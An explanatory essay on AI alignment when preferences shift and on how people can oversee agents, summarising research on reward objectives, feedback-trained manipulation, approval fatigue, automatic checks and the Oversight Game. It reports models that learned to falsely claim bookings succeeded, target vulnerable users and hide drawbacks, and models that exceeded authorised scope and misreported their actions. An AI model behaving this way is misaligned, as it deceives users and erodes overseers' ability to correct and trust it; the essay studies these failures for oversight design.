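The assistance game assumes that what the person wants, θ, stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process consists of

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S and A are the states and actions as before, Θ is the set of conditions the person's mind can be in, and each θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function

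T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ together, so an action can change both. Here θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning a reward function from feedback can't separate them.

An agent influences the person if its actions change the probabilities of how her θ develops, compared with doing nothing. The model is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every θ she could reach. Someone then has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each action. A designer could treat θ as part of the state and use a single reward function, but would still have to make that decision.

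In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end she is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

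The example has no numbers, so suppose that the two Alices would score a week of each approach like this, with 0 for a week in which the assistant does nothing:

| | Encourage healthy meals | Soothe her and order fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Worried Alice | 2 | −12 |
| Soothed Alice | −2 | 8 |

One week of soothing is enough to change her, and the change lasts.

### Which Alice should the assistant satisfy?

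Over ten weeks, the three simplest objectives give these totals:

| Objective | Formula | Who judges | Always encourage | Always soothe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀ | Alice as she was at the start | 20 | −120 |
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ | Alice as she is each week | 20 | 60 |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H | Alice as she is at the end | 20 | 80 |

Under real-time reward, which resembles the objective of recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, the assistant accepts one bad week in return for nine good ones. Soothing yields more total reward once the assistant plans at least four weeks ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a predictable, irreversible change between them. If the person's average reward after the change would be higher than any she could get without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead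 will cause the change.

Final reward is worse, because the worried Alice's objection no longer counts at all. Carroll and colleagues say final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge a response after reading it.

Initial reward protects Alice here, but it can also hold her to an outdated preference. If her doctor gives her the all-clear in week five, the assistant will still refuse her a hamburger. Initial reward can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one.

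Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives:

- **Natural shifts.** The assistant uses the preferences she would probably have had without it. If there was a 70% chance that Alice would have given up worrying by a certain week, fast food scores 0.3 · (−12) + 0.7 · 8 = 2.0 that week and healthy food −0.8. The assistant orders the fast food, although she asked for help precisely because she might give up.
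- **Constrained real-time reward.** The assistant satisfies her current wishes but must leave the development of her preferences exactly as it would have been without it. It can't soothe her, but it can't strengthen her resolve either.
- **Myopic reward.** The assistant considers only the present step. It wouldn't soothe the worried Alice, but it might show her clickbait, which pleases at once and disappoints later. It would also be bad at a task with ten connected steps.
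- **Privileged reward.** Someone picks one θ as the right one, such as Alice when she is calm and well informed. This only moves the problem to whoever picks, and can still push a person towards a life they will hate, as with the poet.
- **ParetoUD.** Every version of the person must expect to do at least as well as if the assistant did nothing, and no other policy that meets this condition may be better for one version without being worse for another. With the numbers above, neither encouraging nor soothing qualifies, and nor does any mixture of the two, so the assistant does nothing.

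Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They also doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if an AI system showed him some, he would become a believer and want more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it did, she would feel energetic and be glad of the nudges. Both examples have the same structure and the same rewards:

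| | Leave the person alone | Show theories, or nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | −100 |
| After the change | −100 | 100 |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, but no objective that uses only these numbers can do both. One objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this but argue that nobody could list and measure every such difference for a system that deals with many kinds of people and situations.

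### Why training on approval can make approval easier to get

The assistant in the Alice example illustrates a broader argument about agents that developers train on people's later approval:

1. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns approval.
2. Approval depends on what the person knows and wants when she gives it, as well as on the quality of the work.
3. The agent can affect what she knows and wants.
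4. In some cases, this earns more approval than doing better work would.
5. Training comes across such behaviour, and nothing else in training penalises it enough to stop it.

If all five premises hold, training will tend to produce an agent that makes approval easy to get, even if the agent doesn't intend this. The first three premises are hard to deny for such an agent, and the fourth only has to hold in some cases, so most of the uncertainty is about the fifth.

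In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and repeatedly trained it further on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

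Here the model mostly exploited what users didn't know. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation made them enjoy it if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it and then rate the model highly. This is closer to what happened to Alice, but Williams and colleagues admit the setup is unrealistic.

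In a therapy setting, the model learned to identify the users who rewarded harmful encouragement, even when they were only 2% of users, and behaved normally with the rest. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in this setting. When a second model filtered the booking data to remove conversations it judged harmful, the trained model stopped lying but steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

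The experiment shows that the fifth premise can hold, but not how often it does in products. The models are old, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten steps didn't clearly increase the harm, which Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The results therefore don't show what would happen over a task with hundreds of actions.

### If nobody trains the agent on this user's approval

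Most agents don't learn from the approval of the person they are currently working for, so the first premise doesn't directly apply to them, and their training gives them no incentive to change what this particular organiser wants. They may still have learned from other people's ratings. An instruction such as "keep revising until she approves" could also create that incentive, if the agent plans how to get her approval.

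For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of them work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments, or lead her to act against her values. Severe potential for distorting beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects received a higher share of thumbs up than usual.

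Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores responses during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it didn't reliably discourage such harm and sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential for it. This supports a weaker version of the first premise, that training on many people's approval affects how an agent treats someone new. The ratings don't show that manipulation caused the approval, since users who want to be told what to do may also give higher ratings. A few users, including one who said "it wasn't me", later regretted sending messages that the AI had written for them.

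The second and third premises don't depend on training. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI system. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. After exclusions, 529 participants had talked to an AI system (GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6) and 415 to a person. Only participants who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made participants more willing to choose it in future, whether or not they had chosen it at first.

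In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI system for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations had been personal. In both cases, the change happened without anyone training the model on these participants' approval. Some of the change may just be learning, because someone who expected a useless reply and got a decent one has reason to try again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its users over 20 daily sessions. The impact depended on both that strength and the amount of exposure.

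An agent can change what someone wants even if it has no incentive to. These studies measured conversations, mostly about personal matters, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to someone whose agent is booking hotels. Removing approval from training should weaken an agent's incentive to change what people want, but the organiser could still get used to whatever the agent keeps proposing.

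### Rules for how an agent may influence someone

If an agent can't avoid influencing what a person wants, perhaps the rules should cover how it does so. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, so an assistant always helps form the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

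They keep the person's beliefs, b, separate from her preferences, θ. They also separate the agent's action, a, from the way it presents information and asks questions, m. All of these can affect what she believes and wants next. The agent should try to improve her well-being, but only within five constraints:

1. **Inner coherence.** Conflict between her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, added up over the task, must stay below a limit.
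2. **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back from the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
3. **Bounded influence.** Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** The agent must not be expected to increase her factual errors about matters that shape her preferences.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less certain the agent is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

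The third has the most explicit formula:

Σ d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

Here d is the distance between the preferences she is expected to have under the agent's policy π and under the baseline π₀, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit, δ_max, applies to the distance at each step. Kanwal and Tran intend it to control how fast she changes, but as written it limits only how large the distance may be, so the agent could reach that limit in one step.

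Alice's case shows why the constraints have to be used together. Once the assistant has soothed her, her appetite and her goals may no longer conflict, and she is happy with the result, so the soothing could pass the first two constraints. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the assistant has already changed the person who looks back. The third constraint could rule out the soothing, and the fourth would if the assistant had told her something false about her health.

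The obvious objection is that someone has to choose the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance, and thereby decide which influence is legitimate. Kanwal and Tran concede this. They say that their constraints are not the only reasonable ones, and that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences involve harm such as addiction. They see making these choices explicit as the advantage of their approach. That is useful, but so far they have only sketched a method and have not supplied its most important numbers.

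### The conference she would have refused

Under initial reward, the organiser's January judgment counts, so the agent shouldn't book the hotel with the sponsors. Under final reward, her March approval counts, so it should. ParetoUD rules out the booking if in January she would have preferred no help to this conference. None of these objectives takes account of how she came to approve, so each gives the same answer whether she changed her mind after talking to two speakers or gave in to the agent's nagging. The answer is the same even if she approved because she learned about the entrance, unless the designer separates her beliefs from her preferences.

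Kanwal and Tran's constraints can distinguish some of these histories. Correcting her mistake about the entrance satisfies epistemic integrity, while showing her misleading pictures of the other halls probably violates it. Nagging her with true statements doesn't violate it, so bounded influence has to rule that out. But a limit on the total change would also count against an agent that had given her good reasons to reconsider.

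The result also depends on the baseline. Say her openness to sponsors rises by one point a week, from 1 to 9 out of 10, and would have stayed at 1 without the agent. The weekly gaps add up to 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36, which exceeds a limit of 20. If the baseline is instead a human conference planner who would have raised her openness by half a point a week, the total is 18 and the agent passes.

The agent could at least make sure she notices the change. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people the instructions they had written for an AI system in an earlier study, asked 530 of them whether these still represented their preferences, and let them edit the text. The agent could do the same with a note she wrote in January, and ask what changed her mind. If she mentions the entrance, she can check whether it will stay clear. If she can't think of a reason, she may want to see the other halls again.

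This check can't prove that the organiser's new preference is legitimate, because if the agent has steered her, she could still edit her note and give the agent's arguments as her own. The note also shouldn't bind her, because people are entitled to change their minds. But if the plan conflicts with the note, the agent has good reason to stop and ask her. It should ask before it pays the deposit, while she has less reason to defend the choice.

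## What oversight the person can keep

A question about the motorway hotel helps the organiser only if the agent waits for her answer and then acts on it. She also has to know that paying the deposit is the step that commits her. Oversight depends on four conditions:

1. She sees what matters, such as the cancellation terms.
2. She understands it well enough to judge it.
3. She can act before the damage happens.
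4. The agent obeys her.

A clear report can't help a person stop a payment if it arrives the day after, and they won't press a stop button unless they know something is wrong. If each of the four conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66% of the time.

### Four ways to supervise one task

Suppose the agent needs 200 actions to arrange the conference. The organiser could approve every action, approve a plan at the start, check the work at a few milestones, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The times below are rough guesses.

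| Form of oversight | Her time | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 100 minutes | She understands less and less of what she approves |
| Approve the plan | 10 minutes | The plan can't show her what comes up later |
| Check at four milestones | 20 minutes | The agent may do something irreversible between two checks |
| Watch and interrupt | As long as the task takes | She may notice too late |

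Interrupting works best against harm that builds up slowly. If the agent sends 80 invitations with the wrong date, one every ten seconds, and she notices after a minute, she can still stop more than 70 of them. A payment goes through in a single action, so by the time she sees it, she can't interrupt it. Milestone check-ins have the same weakness unless they come just before the agent pays the deposit, sends the invitations and books the speakers' flights. She sees a plan early, when the timing experiment suggests that correcting the goal helps most, but she can't learn from it what the agent will do if the caterer cancels.

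The organiser can choose a different form of oversight for each step of the task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has, instead of letting it grow with the agent's abilities. In the same way, the organiser might let a very capable agent compare venues unsupervised and still approve every payment herself.

### What it takes to approve everything

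Approving each action seems the safest choice, because nothing happens without her consent. At 30 seconds each, 200 approvals take 100 minutes. Suppose ten of the actions are bad and she catches each of them with probability 0.95. The chance that at least one gets past her is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

To bring this below 5%, she would have to catch about 99.5% of bad actions.

People who review an agent's requests appear to do far worse than that. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but notes that it stops users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests. This alone doesn't prove they are careless, since most requests are harmless.

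For a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

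At those rates, the organiser would catch 17% of the bad actions in the first 50 requests and 5% of those in the other 150. If the ten bad actions were spread evenly, she would catch fewer than one on average in her 100 minutes.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, a program that reviews each action before it runs and blocks those it classifies as too risky. It blocked 89% of them. The table shows what these rates would mean for ten bad actions if the reviewer caught or missed each one independently.

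| Reviewer | Share caught | Average number missed out of ten | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer in the example | 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Automatic check | 89% | 1.1 | 69% |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 8.6 | over 99.9% |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 9.5 | over 99.9% |

Using both kinds of review would have helped very little in this study. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

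The study probably understates how well people review commands in their own work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Anthropic also makes and sells the program that performed better. Commenting on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation wear people out. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

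Evidence from real use suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, a language model graded the sessions. Users also chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

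On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. If the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

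The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It may not flag a free, cancellable booking at a hall the organiser will dislike, so she still needs a way to judge the agent's choices. Reviewing a plan may suit her better than approving requests one by one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, but plans also give them more to disagree with. Nobody has tested whether people spot a dangerous step more often in a plan than in a single request.

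### How experienced users supervise

Many people stop approving individual actions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026, before the change of default) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

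Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude Code stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

This is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The analysis also included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

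The study also counted how often the agent stopped to ask. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons on each side, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
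| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
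| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

In under a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections. If that share also held for experienced users, they interrupted Claude Code to do this in about 3% of turns. Interruptions are an imperfect measure of how much people oversee an agent, because many have nothing to do with a mistake.

The agent's questions are encouraging, but Anthropic did not test whether it stopped to ask at the right moments, and acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary. Claude itself assigned the labels for complexity and reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data by hand. All the data came from one provider. Most of it concerned software, which people can run to see whether it works, whereas an organiser can't test her conference in advance.

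In the data on other companies' agents, people appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. These are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, a task with 200 actions would contain one or two, which the organiser could approve in about a minute. Organising a conference probably involves more, since it includes payments and letters to other people. Even if there were ten, she could spend three minutes on each and need only half an hour. The difficulty is making sure the agent identifies the irreversible actions.

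### Acting or asking, trusting or overseeing

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyses an agent that decides when to consult a person. It extends the off-switch game from one decision to many. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action, and a layer around it chooses whether to act without consultation ("play") or to ask. At the same moment, the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

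| | She trusts | She oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The action goes ahead | She can replace the action or shut the agent down |

If the agent doesn't ask, the organiser can't stop it, even while she is watching. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to represent situations where forcing an agent to stop would be impossible or too costly.

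Their main theorem concerns a single step at which the agent switches from asking to playing. If the switch doesn't make the agent worse off, it doesn't make the person worse off either. The theorem needs two conditions. The first is that the game has a "potential", a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing only their own policy. The agent's expected total reward V_A and the person's V_H then split into

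V_A = Φ + U_A

V_H = Φ + U_H

where U_A depends only on the person's policy and U_H only on the agent's. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

To prove this, suppose the agent gains 3 by playing. The person's policy hasn't changed, so neither has U_A, and Φ must have risen by 3. Her reward therefore rises by 3 plus the change in U_H, which can't be negative under the second condition.

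The second condition excludes someone who values being asked for its own sake. If being bypassed lowers the organiser's U_H by 5, the agent gains 3 but she loses 2. Many people probably feel this way, and being consulted was one of the four kinds of preference that could make her prefer one run of the agent to another.

If the game has no potential, the agent's gain may be the person's loss. Overman and Bayati prove weaker guarantees for games that come close to the ideal. If the two players' total rewards never differ by more than δ, the person is certain to gain only when the agent gains more than 2δ. If each player's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private amount no larger than κ, a switch that benefits the agent can cost the person at most

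4κ / (1 − γ)

where γ again makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a private amount of only 0.1, this limit is 40. For comparison, the penalty for an unsafe action in one of their experiments is 50. The longer the task, the closer γ has to be to 1 for the later steps to matter, and the less the guarantee is worth.

A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the two players exactly the same reward. The theorem then holds by definition, since anything that benefits one player benefits the other. The difficulty is getting a real agent to pursue that reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if the players can avoid unsafe actions altogether, some pair of policies does so with the least possible oversight. But someone first has to specify which actions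 are unsafe in each situation.

In the first experiment, an agent had learned a route through a grid before lava appeared on it. A program played the person's part, and the system took a random step that avoided the lava whenever the agent asked and the program oversaw. Unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero during training, and the agent and the program ended up intervening in 28% of steps. At that rate, a task of 200 actions would have 56 interruptions.

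In the second experiment, an agent used tools in 144 scenarios, such as one where it gives guests access to a smart lock but the user's instructions are incomplete. One language model decided when to ask, and another stood in for the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. If 5 of the organiser's 200 actions were risky, she would get about 13 questions, 5 of them necessary.

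That would be a manageable number, but no people took part, and a model played the human. Joint oversight of a risky step always led to a safe one. The testers who approved commands for Anthropic clearly got worse at checking as the questions added up, but the model didn't. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

### What the agent has to report

An agent can ask at the right moment and still leave the organiser unable to answer, because she doesn't know what it has done. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list twelve problems that arise when people and agents try to understand each other. Five concern what the agent has to tell the user, three concern what the user has to tell the agent, and four affect communication in both directions. For the conference, the agent's five might look like this:

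| When | What she needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | What the agent can do | It can hold rooms but can't negotiate prices |
| Before | What it is about to do | It will pay a non-refundable deposit on Friday |
| During | What it is doing now | It is waiting for two speakers to reply |
| During and after | What side effects its work has | Two other hotels are still holding rooms for her |
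| After | Whether it achieved the goal | The hall is booked, but it has no step-free entrance |

People most easily overlook the side effects. An agent can truthfully report that the hall is booked while two hotels are still expecting her guests. If it reports only on the goal, it can leave her with bills and obligations she doesn't know about.

The user has to convey what the agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect and what it should do differently next time. Bansal and colleagues stress that telling the agent is not enough, since it may misunderstand or ignore her, so she also needs a way to check that she and the agent mean the same thing. In their example, an agent fixing a programming bug may repair the code but forget to update the tests, introduce a security flaw, or remove an unrelated feature. The user will miss these problems if she asks only whether the bug is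 gone.

One of the four general problems is how much detail to include. If the organiser spent five seconds on each of 200 log entries, she would need about 17 minutes and might still overlook the deposit. A summary is quicker to read, but the agent then decides what matters. The agent could report every payment, every promise to another person and every departure from the plan, and leave the rest in a log she can open. It should also attach evidence, such as a hotel's written confirmation, so that she doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

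### When the agent oversteps or misreports

OpenAI's experience with a model trained for long tasks shows why independent records matter. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused limited internal access to the model after it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI observes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests, worked on the model's behaviour over long tasks, gave users more visibility and control, and added monitoring of whole courses of action.

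Monitoring an agent's whole course of action can reveal problems that checks on single actions miss. Suppose the organiser has set a total limit of 8,000 euros, and a payment program rejects any single payment above 5,000. Three deposits of 3,000 euros would each pass, although together they would exceed her limit by 1,000.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back with testers, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra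 Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations.

Both articles rely largely on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, and neither gives rates, so readers can't tell how common the behaviour was. OpenAI also found these problems in testing, before release. But in a dialogue over preferences, the person assumes that the agent will stay within the agreed scope and report honestly.

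An agent might not always follow the answer to its question. Before the agent booked a venue, learning whether the organiser preferred low cost or quiet was worth 3.6. If the agent followed her answer with probability r and otherwise booked the quiet venue, the answer would be worth only 3.6r. Interrupting her would still subtract 1, so the agent would do better not to ask if r were below 0.28. Being asked might even harm her if it made her believe that she had settled the matter.

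False reports are a separate problem. Suppose an agent exceeds its limits in 10% of tasks and always says so truthfully when it has kept to them. The value of a reassuring report depends on how often the agent admits that it has gone too far:

| Admits exceeding its limits | Chance that it exceeded them, given a report that it didn't |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.1% |
| 50% of the time | 5.3% |
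| 20% of the time | 8.2% |
| Never | 10% |

The rates are invented, but they show how little she learns from an agent that rarely admits a breach. Its reassurance lowers the chance of a breach only from 10% to 8.2%. Asking it more questions won't help much if it answers them in the same way. She would learn more from her bank statement and her folder of sent emails, as long as the agent can't alter them.

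Such records only show her what happened. They don't make the agent obey, and they may reach her after the payment. The payment program still enforces her budget. In the Oversight Game, by contrast, an agent that oversteps without checking back has chosen to play, so her decision to oversee has no effect.

### Should anyone have to approve every action?

Anthropic argues that it is too early to prescribe how people should supervise agents. It opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. In the later experiment, most testers approved dangerous commands they should have refused, which strengthens this argument.

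Anthropic has a commercial interest in how often its agent must ask for approval. It reports that users at businesses that adopted automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but a company that profits when its agent asks less often shouldn't be the only one to decide when the agent has to ask.

There are other reasons to require some human approval. Interrupting the agent comes too late for a payment or an email that takes effect at once. The organiser's agent also affects her speakers, who never agreed to its settings and can't stop it. The experiment showed that people review badly when requests keep coming, but it did not test how well they review when the agent asks only twice in a whole task, both times about something that matters.

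Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

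Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The disagreement with Anthropic is therefore smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic also wants people to be able to understand and intervene, though the Act makes this a legal duty for certain uses. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Even then, it probably wouldn't cover an agent that only books halls and caterers.

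I think it would be a mistake to require approval for all 200 actions, but not for the few that are both serious and irreversible. Approving those would take little of the user's time, and she could refuse before any harm was done. Whoever enforces such a rule should also check whether people are evaluating the requests they approve. They could do what Anthropic did with its testers, which was to occasionally insert a request for a harmful action that was only simulated and count how many people refused it. In that study, 910 of 1,053 people approved the dangerous command, and under a rule that required only a click, all 910 approvals would have counted as human oversight.
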